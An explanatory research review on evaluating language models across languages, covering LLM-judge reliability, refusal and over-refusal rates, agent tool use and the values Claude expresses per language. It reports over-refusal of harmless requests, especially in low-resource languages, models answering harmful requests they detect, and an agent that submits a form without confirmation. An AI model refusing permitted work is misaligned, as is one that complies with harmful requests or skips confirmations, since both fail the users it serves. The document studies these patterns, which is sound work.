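*Does the Judge Prefer English?* (Yin, 2026) used 419 instructions, each with a better and a worse response. GPT-4.1 Mini translated them into Chinese and into a mixture of Chinese and English. Four judges then chose which response was better, seeing each pair in both orders. These comparisons and a separate test for language preference produced 13,408 verdicts.

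Between 10.7% and 14.4% of verdicts changed when the language changed, depending on the judge and the version. Much of this could be noise. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, switching from English to Chinese changed 11.1% of verdicts, but swapping the order of the responses in English changed 9.3%. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 14.2% and 13.6%.

However, all four judges were less accurate outside English, and noise alone should not make a judge consistently worse in one language. GPT-4.1 Mini's accuracy fell from 77.9% in English to 71.7% in Chinese, and DeepSeek's from 89.5% to 86.5%. Translation may explain part of the drop, because a translator that tidies up the worse response makes it harder to tell which response is better. Yin instructed the translator to preserve errors. Leaving out 19 suspicious items made little difference, but the program that flagged them looked only for problems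 such as missing text or changed numbers.

When Yin showed the judges a good response and its Chinese translation, they called it a tie 82% to 98% of the time. When they did choose, they chose the Chinese version more often, so they did not simply favour English.

### Testing judges with damaged answers

Finding pairs of good and bad answers in many languages is expensive. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) makes them automatically by damaging good answers: removing or shuffling sentences, changing numbers, deleting names, or repeating sentences as padding. The judge should prefer the original, whichever answer it sees first. KC tried this on one small judge, a compressed version of Qwen2.5 7B, with ten answers per language and 200 verdicts.

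| Result | English | Hindi | Arabic | Swahili |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Chose the original, ties excluded | 81.5% | 83.5% | 77% | 66% |
| Same verdict in both orders | 63% | 67% | 64% | 48% |
| Preferred the padded answer | 7.5% | 25% | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| Overall reliability score | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.55 |

The reliability score combines accuracy with consistency between the two orders, and subtracts points for favouring one position or longer answers. The gap between Hindi and Swahili is 16 points, or 23% of the Hindi score, though KC describes it as 23 points.

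Swahili is clearly the weakest language here, but the other differences may not mean much. Each percentage for padding is based on only 40 verdicts, of which the judge got 3 wrong in English and 10 wrong in Hindi. The damage may also differ between languages, because the program finds names partly by looking for capital letters, which Hindi and Arabic don't have. The method also tests only crude faults, such as a missing paragraph, so a judge that catches these may still miss subtler ones, such as a reply that is slightly too flattering.

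### Some questions are harder to judge than others

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges on replies to 300 requests for advice or decisions in areas such as finance and hiring, and to 56 requests about violence, crime and similar dangers. GPT-4o Mini wrote the replies in English, and Google Translate put them into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi. The judges answered six yes-or-no questions about each reply, such as whether it was safe and whether it was a refusal.

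The table shows how closely the six judges agreed with one another, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected statistic. Each range covers the six languages.

| Question | Violence and crime | Advice and decisions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Does the reply refuse? | 0.89 to 0.93 | 0.05 to 0.60 |
| Is it helpful? | 0.66 to 0.78 | 0.19 to 0.37 |
| Does it explain its decision? | 0.52 to 0.65 | 0.54 to 0.67 |
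| Does it give warnings? | 0.46 to 0.65 | 0.13 to 0.19 |
| Is it safe? | 0.42 to 0.61 | −0.04 to −0.01 |
| Is it culturally sensitive? | −0.04 to 0.03 | 0.10 to 0.25 |

Refusals of dangerous requests are easy to recognise, and the judges agreed on them in every language. For refusals of advice requests, the agreement scores are low because almost none of the replies were refusals, but the judges gave the same label over 99% of the time. The judges did not share a standard for whether advice was safe. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give it at all.

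Individual judges were also inconsistent across languages. Each judge's alpha across the six languages was at least 0.86 on refusals of dangerous requests, but on cultural sensitivity it ranged from 0.02 for Gemma to 0.80 for Llama. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues read some of the verdicts, they found that the Gemini judge sometimes based cultural sensitivity on whether an answer mentioned local details and sometimes on whether it avoided stereotypes.

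In one case, Gemini labelled a Hindi reply unsafe because it lacked warnings, but labelled the English original safe even though it lacked the same warnings. A researcher who saw only the labels might conclude that Gemini was too strict in Hindi, when it had missed the problem in English.

A model's safety labels can be perfectly consistent across languages and still be useless. GPT-4o Mini gave every piece of advice the same safety label in every language, and it was labelling advice it had written itself.

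### How to check a judge

Researchers often use LLM judges without checking them in the languages being evaluated. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings...* (2026) searched the main archive of computational linguistics papers and found 650 that mention LLM judges, but only 33 that used them to evaluate text in multilingual or low-resource settings. Fifteen of the 33 used judges from a single model family, which was GPT in ten cases. Researchers compared the judge with human or reference labels in 23 of these papers, but sometimes only in English. For example, one team built a judge of dialogue for five languages but checked it against human ratings only in English.

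A first test is to give the judge the same replies in several languages, both good and bad, and see whether its verdicts change. The test needs a noise baseline, such as the share of verdicts that change when the instructions are slightly reworded in the same language. It also has to use the instructions planned for the real study. When Mehrabi and colleagues translated the instructions into the language of the text, Gemma's average score rose by 0.83 on a five-point scale, while Aya's fell by 0.32 overall and by 2.16 for Yoruba.

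This test shows whether a judge treats languages alike, but not whether its judgments are correct. *When Languages Disagree* (2026) reports both consistency and accuracy for a judge on six datasets. On one, the judge's consistency across languages (kappa) was 0.55 and its accuracy was 56%. On another, its kappa was only 0.24 but its accuracy was 74%.

So native speakers also need to label a random sample of the replies in each language, without seeing the judge's verdicts. The sample should include replies the judge did not flag, because any cases it missed will be among those. Comparing the labels with the verdicts shows, for each language, what share of real cases the judge misses and what share of other replies it flags by mistake.

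### When a judge misses more cases in one language

Suppose a model flatters the user in 20% of its replies to business plans, in both Russian and Hindi. A researcher gives an LLM judge 1,000 replies in each language. The judge catches 90% of the flattering replies in Russian but only 60% in Hindi, perhaps because it classifies some of the flattery as ordinary courtesy. In both languages, it wrongly flags 5% of the other replies.

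| Replies | Russian | Hindi |
|---|---:|---:|
| Actually flattering | 200 | 200 |
| Flattering and flagged | 180 | 120 |
| Not flattering but flagged | 40 | 40 |
| All flagged | 220 (22%) | 160 (16%) |

The model seems to flatter Russian speakers 6 percentage points more often than Hindi speakers, although the true rates are the same. The judge's errors could also hide a real difference. If 30% of the Hindi replies were flattering, the judge would flag 21.5% of all Hindi replies, almost the same share as in Russian.

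The researcher can correct for this if she knows the error rates. Let p be the share of replies the judge flags, s the share of real cases it catches, f the share of other replies it wrongly flags, and t the true rate. Then p = st + f(1 − t), so

t = (p − f) / (s − f)

This gives (0.22 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.20 for Russian and (0.16 − 0.05) / (0.60 − 0.05) = 0.20 for Hindi, which removes the false difference.

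In practice, she has to estimate s and f from human labels. If native speakers label 250 of the Hindi replies and find 50 flattering ones, of which the judge caught 30, her estimate of s is 60%. With only 50 cases, the true value could plausibly be from 46% to 74%. This uncertainty in s alone would put the corrected rate between 16% and 27%.

If the labelled replies are a random sample of the same 1,000, a more precise estimate is possible. Human labellers judged 30 of the 40 flagged replies in the sample (75%) and 20 of the 210 unflagged ones (9.5%) to be flattering. Weighting these rates by the shares of flagged and unflagged replies in the whole set gives 0.16 × 0.75 + 0.84 × 0.095 = 0.20, with a standard error of about 2.2 points. The 250 human labels alone would give the same estimate with a standard error of 2.5 points, so a judge this weak in Hindi adds very little precision to the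 labels needed to check it.

A judge is more useful if the researcher can apply its error rates to later batches without collecting new human labels. This works only while the error rates stay the same, and they may change with the topic, the model being tested or an update to the judge. The correction also assumes that the human labels mean the same thing in both languages. If Hindi and Russian speakers have different ideas of flattery, the corrected results will reflect that difference.

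### Why an agent's final result is not enough

An AI agent carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as web search. Suppose the founder asks an agent to register his shop. In Russian, the agent shows him the completed form and asks for confirmation before submitting it, but in Hindi it submits the form straight away. The shop is registered either way, so a test that checks only the result would show no difference.

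An agent that translates a Hindi request into English before searching takes longer and can make a translation mistake that no English test would reveal. If a company writes its safety rules around the steps it has seen the agent take in English, those rules may not cover what the agent does in Hindi.

In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Mukherjee, Bali and Sitaram (2026) compared these steps for eight models in 41 languages. They used 5,776 tasks from six tests of skills such as reading comprehension and common-sense reasoning, and collected 2.38 million runs. At each step, the model could call one of five tools: Search, Calc, Translate, Summarize or Finish. The tools were simulated, so the researchers recorded the calls without running them.

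They scored the similarity of two sequences of calls as

S = 2M / (a + b)

where a and b are the lengths of the sequences and M is the number of calls in matching blocks. If an agent uses Translate, Search and Finish in Hindi but only Search and Finish in English, two calls match and S = 4/5 = 0.8.

Mukherjee and colleagues also ran every task twice in each language to get a noise baseline. At temperature zero, four of the larger models had an average similarity of 0.84 between two runs in the same language and 0.61 between runs in different languages. The second number is 72% of the first, and the ratio for each model was between 71% and 73%. They describe this ratio as the share of a model's way of working that it keeps when the language changes.

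Raising the temperature to 0.5 made the models less consistent within each language but barely changed the similarity between languages. As a result, the share they kept seemed higher, at 79% to 92%. Sarvam-M, a model specialised for Indian languages, had the highest share at this temperature and the lowest at zero.

The 71–73% also includes much chance agreement. With only five tools and short sequences, even runs on different tasks had an average similarity of about 0.56. Correcting for this cuts the share to around 15%. The differences between the four models stay about the same in percentage points, so they are no longer small relative to the share. But the correction may go too far, because two tasks from the same test can require the same steps. Both figures are therefore hard to interpret on their own. The better-supported finding is that sequences differed more between languages than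 within one, for all four models on all six tests.

The results can be distorted even more when the scoring program cannot read a model's output. GPT-OSS-120B had the highest raw similarity scores in the study because the program could not find a tool call in 76% of its runs and scored two empty sequences as identical. The model often wrote sentences such as "We will use Translate" instead of using the required format. With two worked examples added to the instructions, its measured accuracy rose 26-fold, but its accuracy on readable outputs hardly changed. If a model breaks the format more often in Hindi than in English, the same problem can look like a difference in ability.

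Similar steps don't guarantee equally good answers either. The link between similarity and accuracy was only moderate, and it was reversed in a quarter of the combinations of model and test. Accuracy could also vary widely between languages. On one test of common-sense reasoning, Qwen3-235B answered 99% of questions correctly in its best language and 33% in its worst.

A different sequence can be appropriate, since an agent may need an extra search to find the rules for registering a shop in India. The similarity score also gives every call the same weight and ignores what the agent uses it for. Searching for the wrong licence therefore counts as a match, and skipping a confirmation counts no more than skipping a duplicate search. Counting the steps that matter to safety directly is more informative, for example by comparing how often the agent asks for confirmation in each language before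 it submits a form.

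## Refusals of harmful and harmless requests

A model can refuse equally often in two languages and still treat their speakers very differently. Suppose a researcher sends a model 100 harmful requests, such as writing a label that says a herbal tea cures diabetes. She also sends 100 harmless ones, such as asking which herbs to avoid while taking diabetes medicine. These are invented results for Russian and Hindi:

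| Requests | Russian: refused | Russian: answered | Hindi: refused | Hindi: answered |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 55 | 45 |
| Harmless | 10 | 90 | 45 | 55 |
| All | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The model refuses 50% of requests in both Russian and Hindi. But in Hindi it writes almost half of the dangerous labels and withholds almost half of the useful safety advice. The equal rates also depend on the mix of requests. If only 1% of requests were harmful, the model would refuse 11% of requests in Russian and 45% in Hindi.

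Researchers therefore need to measure refusals of harmful requests separately from over-refusal, which is the refusal of harmless ones. Some subtract the second rate from the first to get selectivity, which is 80 points in Russian and 10 in Hindi. Selectivity is a useful summary, but it can't replace the two rates, because a model that refuses 90% of harmful requests and 30% of harmless ones has the same selectivity as a model that refuses 60% of harmful requests and no harmless ones.

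A low refusal rate can also mean that the model didn't understand the request. If it answers a dangerous question in Amharic with garbled text, it hasn't refused, but it hasn't helped anyone do harm. A scorer that looks only for refusals will count this as a safety failure, while one that looks only for harmful content will count it as a success. Recording unusable replies as a separate outcome is better.

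### Refusal rates in 23 languages

In June 2026, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, reported both rates for three small open models: Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests, which Google Translate put into 22 languages besides English. They called a language high-resource if it made up more than 1% of the Common Crawl web archive and low-resource if it made up less than 0.1%. These are the averages for the three models:

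| Languages | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---:|---:|
| High-resource (10) | 87.9% | 1.1% |
| Medium-resource (7) | 78.9% | 1.7% |
| Low-resource (6) | 43.9% | 9.8% |

The models were not simply more permissive in low-resource languages, because they also refused more harmless requests there.

Qwen's results show that the refusal rate for harmful requests can be misleading on its own. Among the low-resource languages, Qwen refused harmful requests most often in Yoruba, at 43.5%, but it also refused 39.8% of harmless requests in that language. In Amharic, it refused 4.4% of harmful requests and 5.4% of harmless ones. In both languages, whether a request was harmful made almost no difference to whether Qwen refused it.

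The amount of text available in a language doesn't by itself determine how often models refuse harmful requests. Gemma refused 86.2% of harmful requests in Swahili, while Llama refused only 57% in Japanese, a high-resource language.

An LLM judge labelled the replies. In a check of 600 replies in low-resource languages, the judge counted 24% as refusals and human annotators counted 21%. That difference is far too small to explain the 44-point gap. It is less clear how many of the replies that weren't refusals could have helped someone do harm. The three models scored between 23% and 35% on Global MMLU in Amharic, Sinhala, Swahili and Yoruba, where guessing would score about 25%, so some of their answers to harmful requests may have been too confused to use.

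### Recognising harm without refusing

When a model answers a harmful request in Swahili, it may have failed to distinguish the request from a harmless one, or it may have done so and still not refused. The reply looks the same either way, so Aziz and colleagues examined the models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They averaged the activations separately for harmful and harmless requests in the ten high-resource languages. The difference between the two averages defines a direction, and a request's position along it is its harmfulness score.

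This score also separated harmful requests from harmless ones in low-resource languages. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful request had a greater than 85% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. If the activations contained no information about harmfulness, the chance would be 50%.

But harmful requests had lower scores in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. Suppose, for example, that harmful requests in English score around 8, harmless ones score around 2, and the model usually refuses requests that score above 5. If the Swahili scores are 4 and 0, the model separates the two kinds of request just as well but refuses neither. When the researchers artificially raised the scores in Qwen, it refused more harmful requests, and the lower-resource languages needed a larger increase.

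The harmless requests were mostly everyday instructions, so the score may partly reflect how models respond to dangerous-sounding words. Harmless requests that sound dangerous would be a stricter test.

Still, the finding affects how developers repair the gap. A model with no internal sign that a Swahili request was harmful would probably need much more training in Swahili, whereas a small adjustment might be enough if the sign is there but too weak. Aziz and colleagues tried an adjustment that leaves the model's parameters unchanged. A small classifier uses the model's activations to label a request harmful or harmless, and the program then raises or lowers the harmfulness score to match. They set the classifier's threshold using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each low-resource language.

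Refusals of harmful requests in these languages rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusals of harmless ones rose from 9.8% to 12.7%. Another method that used the same examples raised refusals of harmful requests to about 60%, but it also refused 52.8% of harmless ones. A developer who tested only harmful requests would have thought this second method worked fairly well.

Even with the better method, the models failed to refuse a third of the harmful requests. In Gemma, the classifier had mistaken 94% of these requests for harmless ones, so better calibration could help. In Qwen, the classifier had correctly flagged 68% of the requests it failed to refuse, but the model answered them anyway. For Amharic, the classifier flagged 84% of all harmful requests, but Qwen refused only 32%. Without local examples, the adjustment still improved Qwen and Gemma but left Llama less selective than before.

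So it makes sense for a developer to test whether a model detects harm in a language before paying for more training data. But the cheaper repair may not work in every language, and the pattern found in three models with fewer than 10 billion parameters may not hold for the largest ones.

### Who bears the cost of safety training

Everyday instructions seldom sound dangerous, so they are a poor test of how safety training affects borderline requests. In *Who Pays More for Safety?* (August 2026), Yoon, Park and Ritter tested four larger open models on harmless requests with alarming wording, such as how to "kill" a Python process, that is, stop a running program.

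They compared each model with a version of it that had lost most of its tendency to refuse. If a model is weak in Thai, both versions should be weak in Thai, so the comparison should mainly show the effect of safety training. They define the safety cost in a language L as

Cost(L) = P(the version without safety training is more helpful | L)

and the marginal safety cost as

MSC(L) = Cost(L) − Cost(English).

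A positive marginal cost means that safety training reduces helpfulness more in that language than in English. GPT-5 Mini judged the replies to 300 requests in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. The researchers also measured how often the safety-trained models gave unsafe replies to a separate set of harmful requests. The columns for other languages give the average of the five non-English languages.

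| Model | Safety cost, English | Safety cost, other languages | Unsafe replies, English | Unsafe replies, other languages |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 3 27B | 17.5% | 36.8% | 5.4% | 6.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 28.4% | 39.3% | 6.7% | 5.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.1% | 50.7% | 7.9% | 13.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 57.4% | 47.1% | 6.7% | 7.0% |

Yoon and colleagues conclude that the marginal cost of safety is consistently higher for people who use other languages than for English speakers. Their results support this for Gemma and Qwen2.5, with average marginal costs of 19.3 and 10.9 points. For Llama the difference is 0.6 points, and for Qwen3 it is 10.3 points in the opposite direction. They attribute Qwen3's low marginal cost outside English to safety mechanisms that don't activate in other languages, but Qwen3 gave unsafe replies about as rarely in those languages as in English.

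They also describe a "double penalty" of higher cost and weaker protection. On average, the two burdens mostly affect users of different models. Gemma has the largest cost gap but only a small safety gap, while Llama has a clear safety gap and almost no cost gap.

The word "cost" can also mislead. At 50%, neither version is more helpful overall, so Gemma's safety-trained version was usually the more helpful one, even outside English, though by a smaller margin there. It may have been more helpful because removing the refusals damaged the other version, whose average score on general tests was about four points lower. This damage was similar across languages, so it probably doesn't explain the gap between them.

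Two further checks suggest that much of the gap is real. On ordinary requests that don't sound dangerous, Gemma's gap shrank from 19.3 points to 6.2 and Qwen2.5's disappeared, so most of the disparity appears to involve borderline requests. Gaps of 13.3 and 8 points remained when the researchers compared only replies of similar length, a check they needed because judges sometimes favour longer replies.

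Over-refusal is part of the problem. On the hardest set of harmless requests, Gemma refused 22% in English and 53% in Vietnamese. Some people would consider some of these refusals correct, since the set includes a question about how people made the homemade explosives used in past conflicts.

On an easier set of requests, Gemma refused less often in Korean (11%) than in English (15%), but its safety cost was higher in Korean (38%) than in English (21%). When both versions answered, the judge usually preferred the answer with more practical detail or broader coverage. Refusal rates don't capture this loss of detail and coverage, because a vague answer isn't counted as a refusal.

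Yoon and colleagues also trained two copies of a smaller Qwen3 model on the same 60,000 multilingual instructions. They added 20,000 safety examples in English to one copy's training data and 20,000 ordinary examples in several languages to the other's. The safety cost for this model was 57.9% in English and averaged 41.6% in four other languages. Safety training in English can evidently reduce helpfulness most in English, so the pattern in Gemma is not inevitable.

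### Refusing in the user's language

A Latvian speaker who gets a refusal in English may not know whether the model has declined the request or malfunctioned, and may also miss any warning or safer alternative in the reply. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* therefore checks both the safety and the language of replies to 1,400 harmful requests in each of 12 European languages.

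OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was the safest model in the study, with unsafe replies to at most 1.9% of the requests in any language. But it nearly always refused with the same English sentence, "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." Only 1% of its replies to German requests and 13% of its replies to Latvian requests were in the language of the request. If the study had counted only unsafe replies, gpt-oss-20b would have looked like the best model for Latvian speakers.

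Safety training can create the same problem. The researchers took versions of Llama 3.1 that no longer refused harmful requests and trained them on new examples. After training on English examples alone, the 8B version gave unsafe replies to 3.6% of Slovak requests, compared with 12.2% for the original Llama. But only 23% of its replies were in Slovak, while the original had nearly always answered in Slovak.

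The larger 70B version continued to reply in Slovak after the same English-only training, but 13.5% of its replies were unsafe. When the training examples covered all 12 languages, the unsafe share fell to 0.7%, and nearly all replies were still in Slovak. The smaller version, however, still often switched languages after multilingual training.

### Joint tests by government institutes

Government AI safety institutes have combined their language skills to test refusals and other safeguards. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports an exercise by an international network, with participants from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. Singapore's institute led the work and ran the tests in all ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay,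 Mandarin Chinese, Swahili and Telugu.

The institutes tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and resistance to attempts to override the model's instructions. The full English set had 699 prompts, some of them harmless. Participants translated more than 6,000 prompts in total, using human translators and machine translation, and native speakers checked the results. An LLM judge scored the replies, and human annotators then reviewed them. Where the two disagreed, the human verdict counted.

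The main measure was the share of acceptable replies, meaning those that were relevant and did not enable harm. It was above 80% for one model and above 60% for the other, though the report doesn't specify which was which. Results in other languages, including Mandarin and Japanese, were generally slightly worse than in English, but within about 10–15% of the English level. Safeguards were strongest for intellectual property and weakest against attempts to override instructions.

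This gap is much smaller than the 44-point gap between high- and low-resource languages in the study by Aziz and colleagues. The results may be compatible, because that study included languages with even less text, such as Amharic and Yoruba. In Swahili, which both studies covered, Gemma 2 9B's refusal rate for harmful requests was 12 points lower than in English. The measures also differ, since a reply can be acceptable without being a refusal.

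The annotators' comments show why refusals are hard to count across languages. Replies in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi tended to avoid a direct no, which Vij and colleagues attribute to politeness norms. A program that searches for phrases such as "I cannot" could miss these refusals. In Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu and Swahili, the models sometimes gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions, so a program that read only the first sentence would wrongly count the reply as a refusal. Garbled or made-up text was more common in Farsi, Telugu and Swahili. The models also mixed other languages into their replies in every language except English and French.

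Most languages had few annotators, and the published results come from a single run per language. Three trial runs in English and two in Japanese gave similar results, but the institutes did not do this check in Telugu or Swahili, where answers may well be noisier.

### What developers report

Some developers publish safety results by language in system cards, the documents that describe how they tested a new model. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. About 98% of its replies to single harmful requests were harmless, with minimal differences between the languages, and it refused 0.06% of harmless requests. But all seven languages are in the high- or medium-resource groups used by Aziz and colleagues, so the test leaves out low-resource languages, where they found the largest gap.

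The two measures can also change differently from one version of a model to the next. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

If the newest models refuse more often in one language than in another, inability to follow the request is a less likely explanation than it is for the small models. According to Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, Claude Fable 5.2 achieves 99.2% of its English score in both Bengali and Swahili, and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 achieves 95.4% in Bengali. But these tests measure ability, so a model could do almost as well in Swahili as in English and still refuse different requests in the two languages.

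## Measuring expressed values in real conversations

Researchers write or choose the requests in a refusal test, and they usually look at one reply to each. But the founder of the herbal remedy shop may talk to a model for an hour. He starts with the name of the shop, mentions that his wife is worried about money, and then asks about the family savings. By that point the model has praised the name and sympathised with his wife, and both may affect its advice.

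### What constructed tests leave out

A constructed test can imitate real requests. In *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, Pourdavood (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 55 items from the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs. Pourdavood phrased each item both as a survey question and as a request for advice that a user might send.

A researcher who writes a test or survey chooses the topics and how often each one comes up. If a model's answers in Hindi and Russian differ on religion but not on cover letters, a test with equal numbers of questions on each topic will exaggerate the difference for people who mostly want cover letters. A survey also covers only the values its designers thought of. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) found that the most common values in real conversations with Claude were helpfulness (23.4% of conversations)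 and professionalism (22.9%). Few of the lists of human values they examined included analytical values such as logical coherence.

The values expressed in a reply also depend heavily on the request. Claude brings up healthy boundaries unusually often when people ask about romantic relationships, and historical accuracy when they ask about controversial events. Anthropic argues that observing real use reveals more about this variation than a traditional, static evaluation could.

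### How Anthropic collected and labelled the values

*Values in the Wild* supplied the list of values for Anthropic's July 2026 comparison of languages. Huang and colleagues started with 700,000 Claude conversations from one week in February 2025. They kept the 44% in which the reply depended more on interpretation than on facts. To protect users' privacy, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet read the conversations and name the values in them.

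In this research, a value is a consideration about what is good or important that appears to influence a reply. For example, if someone complains that their job doesn't match their role and Claude suggests reshaping the role, the reply expresses "personal agency". This describes the text of the reply, not anything inside the model. The Week's *Why AI behaves differently in different languages* quotes Anthropic as explaining that "values" means those "reflected by Claude's behaviour and outputs".

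The result was a list of 3,307 values, three-quarters of which occurred in less than 0.04% of conversations. Among 15,000 conversations in one language, a value that rare would appear about six times at most, which is too few for a useful comparison.

For the 2026 study, Anthropic therefore merged values with similar meanings by hand, which left 339. It then drew a new sample of 309,815 conversations in which users had given Claude a subjective task. According to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, the conversations came from a two-week period in May 2026. The sample covered three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai, with roughly 5,000 conversations for each combination of model and language. Claude marked each of the 339 values as present or absent in every conversation. It also recorded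 the task, the topic and the values the user expressed.

Equal sampling keeps the languages comparable. Without it, Hindi might look warmer only because more Hindi speakers used a warm model. But the sample doesn't reflect what a typical user sees. The Week describes Sonnet 4.6 as the default free model and Opus 4.7 as the premium paid one. If few Hindi speakers pay for Claude, those who do are an unusual group, yet their conversations with Opus 4.7 make up a third of the Hindi sample.

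### Turning 339 labels into four axes

Each conversation is now a row of 339 ones and zeros, with one digit for each label. Many labels carry similar information. For example, replies labelled "warm" are often also labelled "encouraging" and less often "rigorous". Dimensionality reduction uses these patterns to replace many labels with a few numbers.

Suppose there were only four labels. A researcher could give two of them a weight of +1 and the other two a weight of −1, and add up the weights of the labels that are present:

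| Reply to the business plan | Positive framing (+1) | Encouragement (+1) | Accuracy (−1) | Rigor (−1) | Position |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Praises the idea | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Corrects the figures | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Praises the idea and corrects the figures | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Only fixes the spelling | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With real data, a program chooses the weights. The best-known technique, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum on which conversations differ most. It then finds another sum, unrelated to the first, that captures as much as possible of the remaining variation, and so on. Each sum is an axis, and a conversation's position on it is

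z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₃₃₉x₃₃₉

where x is 1 if a value is present and 0 if it is absent, and w is that value's weight.

Anthropic kept four axes. On each one, roughly 250 to 280 of the values contribute less than average, so a small number of values largely determine a conversation's position. The researchers named the ends of each axis after groups of values such as these:

| Axis | Strong contributors at one end | Strong contributors at the other end |
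|---|---|---|
| Deference vs. Caution | accommodation, adaptability | responsible guidance, harm reduction |
| Warmth vs. Rigor | positive framing, encouragement | accuracy, transparency |
| Depth vs. Brevity | nuance, critical thinking | brevity, compliance |
| Candor vs. Execution | intellectual honesty, humility | results orientation, optimization |

The axis names are simplifications. For example, transparency is among the strongest contributors to both Rigor and Candor, and accommodation contributes strongly to both Deference and Brevity.

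The middle of an axis is also ambiguous. In the example with four labels, a reply that is both warm and rigorous has the same position as one that is neither. The Decoder reports that more warmth tended to come with less rigor, and more deference with less caution. But depth and brevity could appear in the same conversation, as could candor and execution. If Claude's replies in some language lean towards execution, they may express more execution values such as optimization, fewer candor values such as honesty, or both. A researcher would have to count the candor values separately to find out whether Claude tells users less about its uncertainty in that language.

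### What 15% of the variation means

The four axes capture about 15% of the variation in the values Claude expresses. According to The Decoder, this is 15% of the variation left after controlling for task, topic and the user's values.

If the 339 value labels varied equally and were unrelated, four axes would capture only 4/339, or 1.2%, of the variation. The four axes capture 15%, which shows that the values occur in patterns. Most of the variation along each axis is between conversations in the same language, so the 15% is not the share of Claude's behaviour that language explains.

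The other 85% could still contain important differences between languages, even between two with the same position on all four axes. The method finds values that vary a lot from one conversation to the next, which may not be the ones that vary most by language. For example, "filial piety", or duty to one's parents, is one of the rarer values in *Values in the Wild*. Claude could express it ten times as often in Hindi as in English without much effect on any of the four axes. A difference like this is plausible, because Labat and colleagues found that family duties were among the subjects on which language mattered most.

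### Where each language falls

These are the languages in which Claude leaned furthest towards each end:

| Axis | Furthest towards one end | Furthest towards the other end |
|---|---|---|
| Deference vs. Caution | Deference: Arabic | Caution: English |
| Warmth vs. Rigor | Warmth: Hindi and Arabic | Rigor: English and Russian |
| Depth vs. Brevity | Depth: English | Brevity: Arabic |
| Candor vs. Execution | Candor: Dutch | Execution: Indonesian |

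Claude's replies differed most across languages on Warmth vs. Rigor, followed by Candor vs. Execution, and differed less on the other two axes. Replies in English and Arabic leaned in opposite directions on all four, with English replies tending towards caution, rigor, depth and candor, and Arabic replies towards deference, warmth, brevity and execution.

Claude also wrote a short description of how each value appeared, and Anthropic grouped the descriptions to see what the positions meant in practice. Warmth in Hindi and Arabic appeared as polite language, humour, playfulness and affirmation of people's ideas and work. Rigor in English and Russian involved challenging assumptions, correcting details and asking for evidence.

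Some of these behaviours have more than one explanation. Hindi grammar requires a choice between levels of politeness, so polite wording may be weaker evidence of warmth in Hindi than in English. In Dutch, Claude's candor included admitting its own errors. If Claude made more mistakes in Dutch, or Dutch speakers pointed them out more often, its measured candor could rise even if it were no readier to admit a mistake. A researcher could check this by looking only at conversations in which the user points out an error and counting how often Claude admits it.

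### How large the differences are

The three models also differ on the same axes. Each model's average below is in standard deviations (σ), which measure how widely individual conversations spread around the overall average.

| Model | Deference vs. Caution | Warmth vs. Rigor | Depth vs. Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.14 towards deference | 0.17 towards warmth | 0.14 towards brevity |
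| Opus 4.6 | 0.09 towards deference | 0.10 towards rigor | 0.08 towards brevity |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.24 towards caution | about 0.07 towards rigor | 0.23 towards depth |

The 0.07 figure follows from the other two, because the models have equal shares of the sample and their averages should sum to zero. Anthropic nevertheless describes Opus 4.7 as leaning furthest towards rigor. The two Opus models are so close on this axis that their order hardly matters.

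To see what such numbers mean for users, suppose two languages differ by 0.2 standard deviations in warmth, and conversations in each follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Pick one conversation at random from each language. The conversation from the warmer language will be the warmer of the two with probability

P = Φ(0.2 / √2) = Φ(0.14) ≈ 0.56

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. The √2 is there because both conversations vary. If the languages did not differ at all, the probability would be 50%, so someone comparing a single Hindi reply with a single Russian one would learn almost nothing about the languages. Even the largest gap in the table, 0.38 between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 on caution, gives only 61%.

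A gap of 0.2 can still matter. With 100 unrelated conversations in each language, the warmer language would have the higher average about 92% of the time. The gap also has a larger relative effect on extreme replies. If 5% of conversations in the cooler language are warm enough to count as flattery, about 7.4% will be in the warmer one, an increase of nearly half.

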